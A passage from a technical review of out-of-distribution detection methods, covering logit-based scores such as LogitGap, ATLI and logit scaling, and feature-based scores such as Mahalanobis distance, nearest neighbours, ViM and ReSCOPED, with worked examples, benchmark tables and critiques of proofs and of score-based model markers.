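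CLIP has no such last layer. It is trained to match images with captions, and its logit for a class measures how well an image matches a text naming that class. In Liang and colleagues' figures for one version, with ImageNet as ID data, the level drifts the wrong way. The top logit averages 28.7 on photographs of textures and 30.8 on ImageNet, but the other logits average 18.9 on textures and 17.3 on ImageNet. In the same setting, the level-dependent scores do badly on textures, with an AUROC of 0.661 for energy and 0.719 for the maximum logit, compared with 0.858 for softmax. This is what one would expect from the objection, but averages can't prove that the drift is the cause.

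Liu and colleagues' own comparison gives another reason to doubt that density explains energy's success. They tested the 2019 paper's model, which had been trained partly as a density model, using its likelihood as the score. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, its AUROC was 0.67 against both house numbers and CIFAR-100. The energy of an ordinary classifier, which there is less reason to read as a density, scored 0.91 and 0.87. Densities are hard to fit, however, and the 2019 model's fit may have been poor.

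### LogitGap

In its full form, Liang and colleagues' LogitGap is the top logit minus the mean of all the others:

$$S_{\text{LogitGap}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K}(z_1 - z_j)$$

For A this is 5.0 − 0.75 = 4.25, and for B it is 2.1 − 1.95 = 0.15. Like softmax, LogitGap ignores the common level, but it doesn't flatten out, so doubling A's logits doubles its score to 8.5. A little algebra shows what it keeps:

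$$S_{\text{LogitGap}} = \frac{K}{K-1}\,(z_1 - \bar z)$$

Full LogitGap is the maximum logit minus the mean logit, multiplied by a constant. If a network's mean logit barely changes from input to input, full LogitGap and the maximum logit must rank inputs almost identically.

LogitGap is also close to the maximum of a very flat softmax. Dividing the logits by a large temperature $\tau$ before the softmax gives $\ln p_1 \approx (z_1 - \bar z)/\tau - \ln K$, which ranks inputs as LogitGap does. At a temperature of 1,000, the softmax maximum is 0.33428 for A and 0.33337 for B. The amounts by which these exceed one third have a ratio of about 28, as do the LogitGap scores of 4.25 and 0.15. ODIN also flattens the softmax with a high temperature, so it already contained much of the idea behind LogitGap.

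With many classes, most logits belong to things that look nothing like the input, and Liang and colleagues found that these low logits overlap heavily between ID images and outliers. The top-N form leaves them out:

$$S_{\text{top-}N} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N}(z_1 - z_j)$$

With $N = 2$, the score is the margin between the top two logits, which is 4.0 for A and 0.1 for B. Performance was fairly stable when $N$ was between 20% and 50% of the number of classes. The variant that uses synthetic outliers to choose $N$ gave $N = 88$ for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

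Liang and colleagues motivate LogitGap with two logit vectors, (0.56, −0.98, −0.98) and (0.98, −0.63, −0.50), which they say differ significantly in magnitude and sharpness. Both have a maximum softmax probability of 0.70. LogitGap barely separates them either, with scores of 1.540 and 1.543, because the second vector is roughly the first with 0.4 added to each logit. The maximum logit does separate them, rising from 0.56 to 0.98. LogitGap's actual advantage over softmax is that it weights all the gaps equally, whereas softmax gives most of the weight to the logits closest to the maximum and compresses large gaps.

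The table compares it with the older scores, listing FPR95 in percent first and AUROC second. The CLIP row uses a fixed $N$ of 200 and averages over three collections of new classes. The other rows average over the OpenOOD benchmark's near and far outliers.

| ID data and network | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Energy | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 78.8 / 0.772 | 77.5 / 0.770 | 81.6 / 0.748 | 75.2 / 0.792 |
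| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 49.1 / 0.846 | 50.1 / 0.843 | 50.5 / 0.840 | 47.6 / 0.847 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 37.2 / 0.898 | 48.2 / 0.899 | 48.3 / 0.900 | 34.9 / 0.906 |

LogitGap has the best average in every row, though for the ImageNet ResNet-50 its AUROC is only 0.0003 higher than softmax's. The gain also varies among versions of CLIP. Replacing softmax with LogitGap lowered FPR95 from 70.6% to 64.6% on the large ViT-L/14, but only from 83.8% to 83.5% on the ResNet-50 version. Outside vision, Liang and colleagues split 50 kinds of environmental sound into 25 known and 25 new classes, and FPR95 fell from 26.4% to 17.5%.

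The LogitGap paper also includes tests that count sketches, artistic renderings and unusually difficult photographs of ImageNet classes as outliers, so the classes stay the same and only the conditions change. Adding LogitGap to two existing methods for fine-tuning CLIP lowered the average FPR95 by 0.5 to 2.2 points.

### LogitGap's two theorems

One theorem in the paper compares LogitGap with softmax directly. It holds that if the softmax temperature exceeds $2(K-1)$, LogitGap's false-positive rate is no higher than that of softmax. The proof assumes logits between −1 and 1, as in CLIP before any rescaling, and averages the gaps over $K$ instead of $K-1$, which doesn't affect the ranking. Writing $\lambda_L$ for LogitGap's threshold and $\lambda_S$ for the softmax threshold, it needs the condition

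$$\frac{\lambda_L}{2(K-1)} \ge \lambda_S$$

No useful pair of thresholds can meet this condition. With logits in that range, the score never exceeds $2(K-1)/K$, so a threshold that accepts at least one input makes the left side smaller than $1/K$. The largest of $K$ probabilities is always at least $1/K$, so a softmax threshold that rejects at least one input must be larger than $1/K$. The proof therefore doesn't establish the theorem. Even if it did, the theorem would matter little, because for 1,000 classes it requires a temperature above 1,998, and at such temperatures softmax and full LogitGap give nearly the same ranking.

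The other theorem concerns why outliers should have smaller gaps. It covers two classes and assumes that the features of each follow a bell-shaped distribution, with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. An outlier's features are a noisy interpolation between the classes:

$$h_{\mathrm{out}} = \alpha\,h_1 + (1-\alpha)\,h_0 + \text{noise}$$

Here $h_0$ and $h_1$ are draws from the two classes, $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and the noise has mean zero. Because the logits are linear in the features, the outlier's average logits lie between those of the two classes. For example, if typical members of class 0 have logits (3, −1) and typical members of class 1 have (−1, 3), a half-and-half outlier has average logits (1, 1). Compared with a class 0 image, its logit for class 1 is higher (1 rather than −1), which is the theorem's conclusion, and its top logit is lower (1 rather than 3).

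This argument assumes that the outlier lies between the classes. If it lies beyond class 0, by half the distance between the two means, its logits are (5, −3) and its gap is 8, twice that of a typical class 0 image. An outlier whose features coincide with those of a known class, as the dogs' features largely did with the cats' in Li and colleagues' experiment, has the same gap as that class. The theorem is also about averages, so even when its assumption holds, it doesn't limit how many outliers go undetected. The measured averages fit the pattern for the collections Liang and colleagues examined, so the assumption describes those outliers reasonably well, but it may not hold for others.

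### ATLI

LogitGap always counts the lower logits against an input. Shijo and colleagues' results suggest this is wrong for some networks, and their own 2025 score, ATLI (Adaptive Top-k Logits Integration), lets the sign vary:

$$S_{\text{ATLI}} = z'_1 + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} s_i\, z'_i, \qquad z'_i = \frac{z_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

$\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $i$-th largest logit over the training images, so $z'_i$ measures how unusual an input's logit is for its rank. The set $M$ contains the ranks selected with pseudo-outliers. The sign $s_i$ is +1 if the $i$-th largest logit is on average at least as large for training images as for pseudo-outliers, and −1 otherwise.

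For A and B, suppose the largest logit has mean 4 and standard deviation 1 in training, the second largest has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and $M$ contains only the second rank. A's standardised values are then 1 and 0, and B's are −1.9 and 2. With a negative sign, A scores 1.0 and B scores −3.9. With a positive sign, which is the wrong one, A would still score 1.0 but B would score 0.1, removing most of the separation that the top logit provides.

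Shijo and colleagues tested ATLI with ImageNet as ID data, on six networks ranging from the small MobileNetV3 to large vision transformers, using 100 of the lower ranks. ATLI's average FPR95 over six outlier collections was 47.8%, compared with 54.5% for the maximum logit, 56.4% for energy and 58.3% for softmax. GEN, a 2023 variant of entropy that gives more weight to small probabilities, came closest among the older methods at 50.5%. On MobileNetV3, however, energy did slightly better than ATLI, at 64.3% against 65.4%. ATLI's AUROC of 0.869 was barely above the 0.867 of ViM, which combines logits with features.

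ATLI needs ID images to estimate its settings, though 1,000 worked nearly as well as 100,000. Choosing ranks separately for each network added less than the full reported gain. A version that used ranks 10 to 80 for every network reached an AUROC of 0.868 and an FPR95 of 50.2%. However, the researchers chose that range after seeing how each rank performed on real outliers, which the adaptive version doesn't use.

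With every rank included and all the signs forced to be the same, ResNet-50d did better with negative signs and MobileNetV3 with positive ones. This matches the earlier comparison of softmax and energy on the two networks, and suggests that LogitGap would suit ResNet-50d better than MobileNetV3.

### Logit scaling

Logit scaling (LTS) goes back to the features for one extra number. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, multiply all the logits of an input by a factor $S(x)$ and then compute the log-sum-exp:

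$$S(x) = \left(\frac{\text{sum of all penultimate features}}{\text{sum of the largest 5\% of them}}\right)^2, \qquad \mathrm{LTS}(x) = \ln \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{S(x)\,z_j}$$

The paper's main text describes the plain ratio, but its algorithm squares it. The idea comes from an observation behind ReAct that outliers often produce a few abnormally strong activations. The ratio is close to 1 when a few features make up most of the total, so the logits hardly change, and the factor is larger when the total is spread over many features.

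Suppose the features behind both A and B add up to 10, with the strongest 5% contributing 5 for A and 8 for B. The factors are then 4 and 1.56, which raise A's score from 5.03 to 20.0 and B's only from 3.10 to 4.23. The separation comes from the features, since the same factor would raise both scores. LTS is also more sensitive than energy to the common level of the logits, because adding $c$ to every logit changes the LTS score by $S(x)\,c$.

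The method needs no images to set up, and the factor leaves the predicted class unchanged. Its designers recommend a setting of 5%, which they chose by comparing values on the same ImageNet outlier tasks used to report their results, so real outliers influenced the choice. With an ImageNet ResNet-50, LTS had an average FPR95 of 19.9% over four outlier sets, compared with 58.4% for plain energy. Over eight network designs, its average FPR95 was 54.8%, better than the 62.3% of OptFS, an earlier method that reshapes the features, but its average AUROC was worse, at 0.842 against 0.857. Djurisic and colleagues acknowledge that LTS does less well on non-convolutional networks. On the large vision transformer ViT-L-16, its AUROC was 0.753, below the softmax baseline's 0.818.

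Shijo and colleagues included LTS in their 2025 comparison and found that it did no better than plain energy on average, with an FPR95 of 56.6% against 56.4%. On ResNet-50d, a close relative of the network on which LTS had reached 19.9% in its original tests, its FPR95 was 87.7%. They used six outlier collections, four of which have the same names as those in the original tests. Even if LTS had missed every outlier in the other two, its average FPR95 over those four would still be above 81%. The outliers therefore can't explain the difference, which must come mostly from the network, its training or the researchers' implementation of the score.

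## Scores computed from internal features

Feature scores use the whole penultimate feature vector, $h$, which can contain information that is absent from the logits. If $W$ is the matrix of the last layer's class weights, adding a vector $u$ to the features changes the logits by $Wu$, so the logits stay the same whenever $Wu = 0$. With 512 features and ten classes, this holds for at least 502 independent directions. If an outlier differs from an ordinary image only along those directions, the two have identical logits and no logit score can separate them.

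Some networks don't lose information this way. A vision transformer with 768 features and 1,000 classes has more logits than features, so its logits generally determine its features. A feature score can still do better, because softmax and energy scores depend mostly on the few largest logits.

### Mahalanobis distance to a class centre

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the class-conditional Mahalanobis score, which takes three steps:

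1. Average the features of the training images in each class $c$ to get the class centre, $\mu_c$.
2. Subtract each training image's class centre from its features and compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the differences, pooling all $N$ images.
3. Measure a new input's distance from every class centre, using $\Sigma$ to adjust for spread, and keep the smallest.

In symbols:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad D_c(h) = (h-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

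The score is $-\min_c D_c(h)$, so high values mean typical. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, rewrite the distance in a form that is easier to read. If $l_d$ is the input's offset from the centre along the $d$-th principal direction of $\Sigma$, and $\lambda_d$ is the variance in that direction, then

$$D_c(h) = \sum_{d} \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

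The same offset therefore counts for more in a direction where the class hardly varies.

Suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes, centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Both classes have a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 0.2 vertically. The point P = (3, 1) lies 1 unit from the right-hand centre, and Q = (5, 0) lies 2 units from it. P is closer, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is (1/0.2)² = 25, compared with (2/1)² = 4 for Q. If the classes follow normal distributions, about 14% of a class's members have a larger Mahalanobis distance than Q, but only about four in a million have a larger one than P.

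The best classifier for these two classes uses only the horizontal feature, because the vertical feature doesn't help tell them apart. P therefore has the same logits as the centre of the right-hand class, so only a feature score can detect it.

Lee and colleagues justify the method by linking it to softmax. If classes are equally common and have normal distributions with the same covariance, the log-odds of two classes $a$ and $b$ are

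$$\ln\frac{p(a \mid h)}{p(b \mid h)} = \frac{D_b(h)-D_a(h)}{2}$$

The squared terms in $h$ cancel, leaving a linear function, which is also what a softmax classifier computes. Lee and colleagues suggest that the features of a trained softmax network might therefore follow such distributions. Linear log-odds don't establish this, however, because many other distributions also produce them. Their experiment is better evidence, since assigning each test image to the class with the nearest centre in Mahalanobis distance matched the accuracy of the softmax classifier.

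With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data and house numbers as outliers, the plain Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.939 on a ResNet, compared with 0.899 for softmax. Lee and colleagues raised this to 0.991 by perturbing the input and combining several layers. But they tuned the layer weights on outliers, as Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) point out in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, so 0.939 is the figure to compare with other scores computed without outliers.

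### Relative and global Mahalanobis distance

A Mahalanobis distance sums contributions from hundreds of directions, most of which may be irrelevant. Ren and colleagues found that, with CIFAR-100 as ID data, CIFAR-10 images differed clearly from the ID data along the 120 directions with the most variance but looked similar to it along the rest. The remaining directions contributed so much to the total that they obscured this difference.

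Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the input's distance from the training data as a whole:

$$R_c(h) = D_c(h) - D_0(h), \qquad D_0(h) = (h-\mu_0)^\top\,\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of all the training features, ignoring labels. In a direction where the classes don't differ, $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma_0$ are nearly equal, so the two terms nearly cancel. Up to a constant, $-R_c/2$ is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio that uses the pooled training data in place of the unknown outliers.

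Used alone, $D_0$ is the label-free global Mahalanobis distance. Barkley and colleagues add 0.0001 to each variance when computing it, to keep the matrix inversion stable. In the two-feature example, the overall horizontal variance is 10, with 1 from the spread within each class and 9 from the gap between the classes. The table adds two points: M, the right-hand centre, and R, midway between the classes. Larger values mean a less typical point.

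| Point | Ordinary distance to nearest centre | Class-conditional $D_c$ | Global $D_0$ | Relative $R_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = (3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| P = (3, 1) | 1 | 25 | 25.9 | −0.9 |
| Q = (5, 0) | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| R = (0, 0) | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The global distance ranks R as the most typical point, although few training images lie there. The relative distance ranks R as the least typical but can't separate P from M, because differences in the vertical direction cancel out. The relative distance should therefore improve detection when outliers differ from the training images along directions that separate the known classes, and worsen it when they differ along other directions.

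In Ren and colleagues' tests on networks trained from scratch, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and from 0.885 to 0.897 with the datasets swapped. It also raised the AUROC on DNA sequences from 0.531 to 0.690. On a large pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, however, the relative distance did worse than the ordinary class-conditional distance, with an AUROC of 0.931 against 0.944. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the irrelevant directions, which would leave little for the subtraction to correct.

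Near outliers remain difficult to detect with the plain method. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.688 for this method over four near-outlier tests with a ResNet-18, and 0.798 after adjusting the covariance.

### Distance to the nearest training examples

The nearest-neighbour score, KNN, makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. If $h_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training example, the score is

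$$S_{\text{KNN}}(h) = -\lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert$$

This score needs no labels, yet it can flag both P and R as unusual because each lies where training points are sparse. Its drawback is storage, as Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with 512 features each, the detector stores 25.6 million numbers, whereas ten class centres and a shared covariance matrix take fewer than 140,000.

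Yahiaoui and colleagues divide each class into clusters, record the smallest and largest value of every monitored feature in each cluster, and count how many of a new input's features fall outside those ranges. The method needs to store only the ranges, and the clusters can capture shapes in the data that a single covariance matrix would miss.

### Residuals outside the main subspace

Training features usually vary strongly along some directions and weakly along the rest. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the strong ones, which span the principal subspace. A residual score measures the part of an input's features outside that subspace. If the columns of $P$ are the principal directions and $\mu_0$ is the overall mean, the residual is

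$$r(h) = (h-\mu_0) - PP^\top(h-\mu_0)$$

In the two-feature example, the principal direction is horizontal, so P has a residual of length 1 while M, Q and R have none.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, which Wang, Li and colleagues proposed in 2022, combines a residual with the logits. It measures features from an origin chosen to absorb the last layer's constants, then treats the length of the residual, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, as the logit of an extra "none of these" class. Ranking inputs by the probability of that class is equivalent to using

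$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \ln\sum_{j} e^{z_j} - \alpha\,\lVert r(h)\rVert$$

The ViM score is the energy score minus a penalty for unusual features. A constant computed from training data scales the extra logit to be as large, on average, as the largest real logit. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) instead describes ViM's residual as the part of the features that the last layer ignores. In the two-feature example, the directions that vary least in training are also the ones the last layer ignores, but this needn't be true in a real network.

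### Scores based on neural collapse

As neural collapse shrinks each class's features, it also tends to arrange the class centres symmetrically in a small subspace. NECO, which Ben Ammar and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures how much of a feature vector's length lies within the principal subspace:

$$S_{\text{NECO}}(h) = \frac{\lVert P^\top h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

The ratio is 1 for a vector entirely inside the subspace and falls as more of the vector points outside it. The ratio is $3/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.949, for P and 1 for M. A class member at an ordinary vertical offset of 0.2 gets 0.998, so P's ratio is still distinctly lower.

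Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, use the classifier's own weights. They prove that under full collapse, a training image's features, measured from the overall mean, point in the same direction as the weight vector $w_c$ of the predicted class. Their score, NCI, adds a term for the size of the features, because ID features tend to lie farther from the origin:

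$$S_{\text{NCI}}(h) = \frac{w_c\cdot(h-\mu_0)}{\lVert h-\mu_0\rVert} + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert_1$$

Here $\lVert h\rVert_1$ is the sum of the features' absolute values, and Liu and Qin choose $\alpha$ using images of random noise. The score can work before the network has fully collapsed. After 50 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, a ResNet-18 separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.913 for softmax.

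The size term matters more when clusters are loose. Liu and Qin report that clustering scores such as nearest neighbours do well on CIFAR-10 but less well on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 forms less distinct clusters. Energy and its variants show the opposite pattern.

### Slope and curvature in ReSCOPED

ReSCOPED, the diffusion-based detector from Barkley and colleagues' study, judges an input by the shape of the feature density around it. Its ratio compares the slope of the log-density with its curvature:

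$$T(h) = \frac{\lVert s(h)\rVert^2}{\kappa(h)}, \qquad s(h) = \nabla \ln p(h), \qquad \kappa(h) = -\operatorname{Tr}\nabla s(h)$$

The vector $s$ points towards more common features and is longer where the density changes faster. Diffusion researchers call this vector the "score", a different use of the word from a number assigned to an input. The curvature $\kappa$ adds up, over all directions, how strongly the log-density bends downwards. The numerator and denominator have equal averages over ID data.

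For a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, $s(h) = -h$ and $\kappa = d$, so $T$ equals $\lVert h\rVert^2/d$, the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions, most samples have a $T$ between about 0.7 and 1.3. The centre has the highest density but a $T$ of 0, and almost no samples lie near it. An input can therefore be suspicious because its $T$ is too low or too high, and a plain density score would miss the inputs whose $T$ is too low.

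Real features don't follow a standard normal distribution, so ReSCOPED learns the density's shape:

1. Run unlabelled ID data through a frozen network and collect the features.
2. Train a small diffusion model to remove noise from these features, which teaches it the slope of their slightly blurred density.
3. Compute $T$ for the training features, estimating the curvature from random directions to save time.
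4. Fit a smooth curve to the distribution of these values, and flag new inputs whose $T$ is rare.

The diffusion model has about 8 million parameters and takes two minutes to train. ReSCOPED adds about 5.4 milliseconds per input when used with the language model Qwen3-4B, so it could screen a prompt before the language model starts to answer.

### No detector wins everywhere

Tajwar and colleagues used two constructed datasets to show that distance and confidence scores can fail in opposite situations. In the first dataset, the outliers lie far from both the training points and the boundary between the classes. Softmax confidence grows with distance from the boundary, so it has an AUROC of 0, while distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1. In the second, the outliers lie close to the boundary, next to a few stray training points. Softmax confidence has an AUROC of 1 on this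 dataset, and the distance score has an AUROC of 0.325.

Tajwar and colleagues found similar disagreement with real images. On a ResNet-34, Mahalanobis had a higher AUROC than softmax on 14 of 16 pairs of ID and outlier datasets, and a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12. With a tenth of the training images, those counts fell to 7 and 3, respectively. They blame the covariance matrix, which needs many images to estimate. For 512 features, the matrix has 131,328 separate entries.

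Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 20 scores to see whether the best-performing ones follow a pattern. They tested the scores on a VGG-13 (a convolutional network) trained from scratch in three ways and on a fine-tuned vision transformer (ViT). The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They used CLIP features to measure how far six outlier collections were from each ID dataset, and grouped the collections as near, mid or far.

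Their ranking method avoids declaring a winner on a trivial difference. It measures performance by the mistakes a detector accepts as its threshold falls, and ranks the scores separately within each combination of datasets and training method. A Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ at all. If they do, pairwise tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, identify the scores that are statistically indistinguishable from the best. The leading scores were:

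| Outliers | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, maximum logit | No single family |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

CTM compares the direction of an input's features with those of the class centres, fDBD estimates the distance to the decision boundary, and NNGuide adjusts the energy score using the nearest training features. Kernel PCA reconstruction error is a residual computed after a nonlinear transformation, and pNML is a likelihood-based score. Softmax-type scores were best at finding ordinary misclassifications on both networks.

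Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the best family of scores depends more on the learned representation than on score design. Networks that differed more in the degree and form of neural collapse also tended to differ more in their ranking of scores, with $r$ between 0.31 and 0.68. Projecting features onto their principal subspace improved the Mahalanobis score on VGG-13 in 50 of 64 comparisons, but not enough to place it among the top scores.

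These results show that the representation matters, but not how much it matters compared with score design. The two networks differ in both architecture and pretraining, so the study can't separate their effects on which scores performed best. On VGG-13 alone, the best-performing scores also changed with the outliers.

The researchers then used eight measures of collapse, computed without outliers, to predict which scores would do well on a new network. This use resembles a marker, but it predicts which detector to use rather than how well the model will perform. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 networks and tested it on ResNet-18s. Compared with CTM, the strongest fixed choice, the best score on the predictor's shortlist cut the average shortfall from the best available score by 51% for near outliers and 84% for far ones. This comparison favors the predictor, because its shortlists contained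 about four to six scores and the best was picked in hindsight, whereas CTM was a single score. Using the predictor also requires knowing whether the outliers will be near, mid or far.

### Detector choice with stronger networks

Barkley and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of detector matters less when the features are good enough. They tested global Mahalanobis and ReSCOPED on 59 pairings of a frozen network with a detection task, 51 in vision and 8 in language. The vision networks included three generations of DINO, a family of networks trained on unlabelled images. The table gives AUROCs averaged first over nine pairings of small-image datasets, then over SSB-hard and NINCO, two harder sets of new classes tested with 200 ImageNet classes as ID data.

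| Frozen network | Small images: Mahalanobis | Small images: ReSCOPED | ImageNet-200: Mahalanobis | ImageNet-200: ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv1, base | 0.961 | 0.942 | – | – |
| DINOv2, base | 0.975 | 0.953 | – | – |
| DINOv3, small | 0.984 | 0.983 | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.887 | 0.882 |

The small-image averages are weak evidence for the claim. Most of the nine pairings score close to 1 on every network, which leaves little room for the detectors to differ. Nearly 90% of Mahalanobis's improvement from DINOv1 to DINOv3 comes from one pairing, CIFAR-10 against house numbers, where its AUROC rises from 0.761 to 0.990. Against CIFAR-100, DINOv2 scores higher than DINOv3 at the same size (0.952 versus 0.923).

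ImageNet-200 gives better support. The gap between the detectors falls from 0.093 on the small DINOv3 to 0.037 on the base model and 0.005 on the large one, although the better detector changes at each step. SSB-hard is flawed, since Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found in *In or Out?* that 41.6% of a sample of its images contained objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The share containing one of the 200 classes used here should be smaller. NINCO avoids this problem because Bitterwolf and colleagues checked every image by hand, and the gap shrinks there too, from 0.088 to 0.038 to 0.002.

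Stronger frozen features can also match fine-tuned ones. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, ReSCOPED reached 0.943 on the large DINOv3 without labels or fine-tuning. On an older vision transformer, fine-tuning raised the performance of Ren and colleagues' class-conditional Mahalanobis score from 0.672 to 0.944.

For language, Barkley and colleagues averaged each network's activations over all the words in a text. CLINC150 tests whether a detector can find requests outside a set of known intents, and SST tests whether it can tell film reviews from other kinds of text.

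| Frozen network | CLINC150: Mahalanobis | CLINC150: ReSCOPED | SST: Mahalanobis | SST: ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

On CLINC150, ReSCOPED and Mahalanobis both improve with model size, and they are nearly tied on every Qwen3 model. On SST, the gap closes only because ReSCOPED improves. Mahalanobis does better with BERT, a much older and smaller model, than with any of the Qwen3 models, so a larger network doesn't guarantee better detection. For Qwen3-4B, choosing the simpler of the two detectors would lose little, but it is unclear from the study whether nearest-neighbour or residual scores would also converge.

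## From a score for one input to a number for a whole model

A detection score gives one number per image, but a marker has to give one number per network. The simplest way to build a marker is to run the network on every image in an ID dataset, score each image and summarise the scores:

$$m(\theta, D_{\mathrm{ID}}) = R\big(S_\theta(x_1), \dots, S_\theta(x_n)\big)$$

Here $S_\theta(x_i)$ is the score of the $i$-th image under a network with parameters $\theta$, and $R$ is a summary of the scores, such as their mean. Two choices of $R$ applied to the same scores can rank two networks in opposite orders.

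### Ways of summarising the scores

Suppose one network has confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.41 on five ID images, and another has a confidence of 0.85 on all five. Both have a mean of 0.85, but the first has a higher median (0.97 against 0.85) and a higher standard deviation (0.22 against 0).

A low quantile describes the ID images with the lowest scores. The fifth percentile is also the threshold used to compute FPR95, but it doesn't show what share of outliers score above that threshold.

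Computing an AUROC requires two groups of inputs. Without outliers, the obvious choice is to split the in-distribution images into those the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. The AUROC then measures how well the score ranks correct predictions above mistakes. This split requires class labels, but the mean, quantiles and spread of a logit score can be computed without them.

### The logit markers in Chou and colleagues' study

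Chou and colleagues adapted three markers from the logits: "averaged confidence (AUROC)", entropy and energy. Their appendix gives formulas for the statistical and geometric markers but not for these three. The paper refers readers to a public code repository for reproducing its figures, but its wording leaves several details unclear.

Average confidence and AUROC are different summaries, so the first label is ambiguous. Suppose network 1 has confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three correct predictions and 0.6 on a mistake. Its average confidence is 0.75 and its AUROC is 1. Network 2 has confidences of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 on its correct predictions and 0.98 on its mistake. Its average confidence is 0.97 and its AUROC is 0.33. The citation doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because it points to a benchmark of corrupted images instead of Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax baseline, as one would expect.

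"Entropy" most likely means the average of the entropies of the individual predictions. The alternative, the entropy of the average prediction, would be close to its maximum for any accurate network on CIFAR-10, because the dataset has equal numbers of images in each class. The paper doesn't specify a sign or a temperature for energy. Changing the sign would only reverse the direction of a correlation, but changing the temperature could alter its strength. The correlation chart on Chou and colleagues' conference poster has columns for AUROC and entropy but not energy.

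The choice of images used to compute the markers also matters. The appendix says the measures come from ID training data unless stated otherwise, while the main text says the main figures use test or validation data. Every CIFAR-10 network in the study has a training accuracy above 99%, so average confidence or AUROC could be quite different on training data than on test or validation data.

### The argument for score-based markers

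The case for using a summary of detection scores to predict behaviour on OOD data rests on four premises:

1. The score tracks how typical an input is of the ID data.
2. The average score over ID images says something about the model.
3. The averages of different models are comparable.
4. Differences between models on ID data go with differences in their behaviour on OOD data.

Working through the formulas is largely enough to examine the first three premises, but testing the last one requires experiments on many trained networks. The relation it assumes may not always have the same sign. On Chou and colleagues' poster, entropy correlates with transfer to new classes at −0.62 among ResNet-18 networks and at 0.85 among VGG-19 networks.

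### Typicality or difficulty

Detection experiments partly support the first premise, since many scores rank ID images above many kinds of outlier. But a marker built from ID images depends on how the score varies within the ID data, where a logit score mostly reflects how clearly the network separates the classes. For example, a sharp photograph of an unusual truck can receive higher confidence than a blurred photograph of an ordinary one.

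This helps explain why softmax-type scores were best at detecting ordinary misclassifications in the comparison by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier. A low average confidence may therefore mean that many images are ambiguous to the network, even if none is unusual. Distance scores are arguably better measures of typicality, because they compare an image's features directly with those of the training images.

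### What an average reveals about the model

An average over ID images depends on the images as well as the network. Harder photographs lower the average confidence of most networks, so a fair comparison uses the same images for every network. Even then, much of the average may repeat something the user already knows. Average confidence splits into two parts:

$$\text{average confidence} = \text{accuracy} + (\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy})$$

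The part in brackets is the network's overconfidence. A network with 93% accuracy and 97% average confidence is overconfident by 4 percentage points. If average confidence is a better marker than ID accuracy, the improvement must come from this overconfidence.

For some feature scores, the average contains no information about what the network has learned. Take the squared global Mahalanobis distance and average it over the same $n$ training images that supplied its mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$:

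$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(h_i-\mu_0) = \operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_0^{-1}\Sigma_0\big) = d$$

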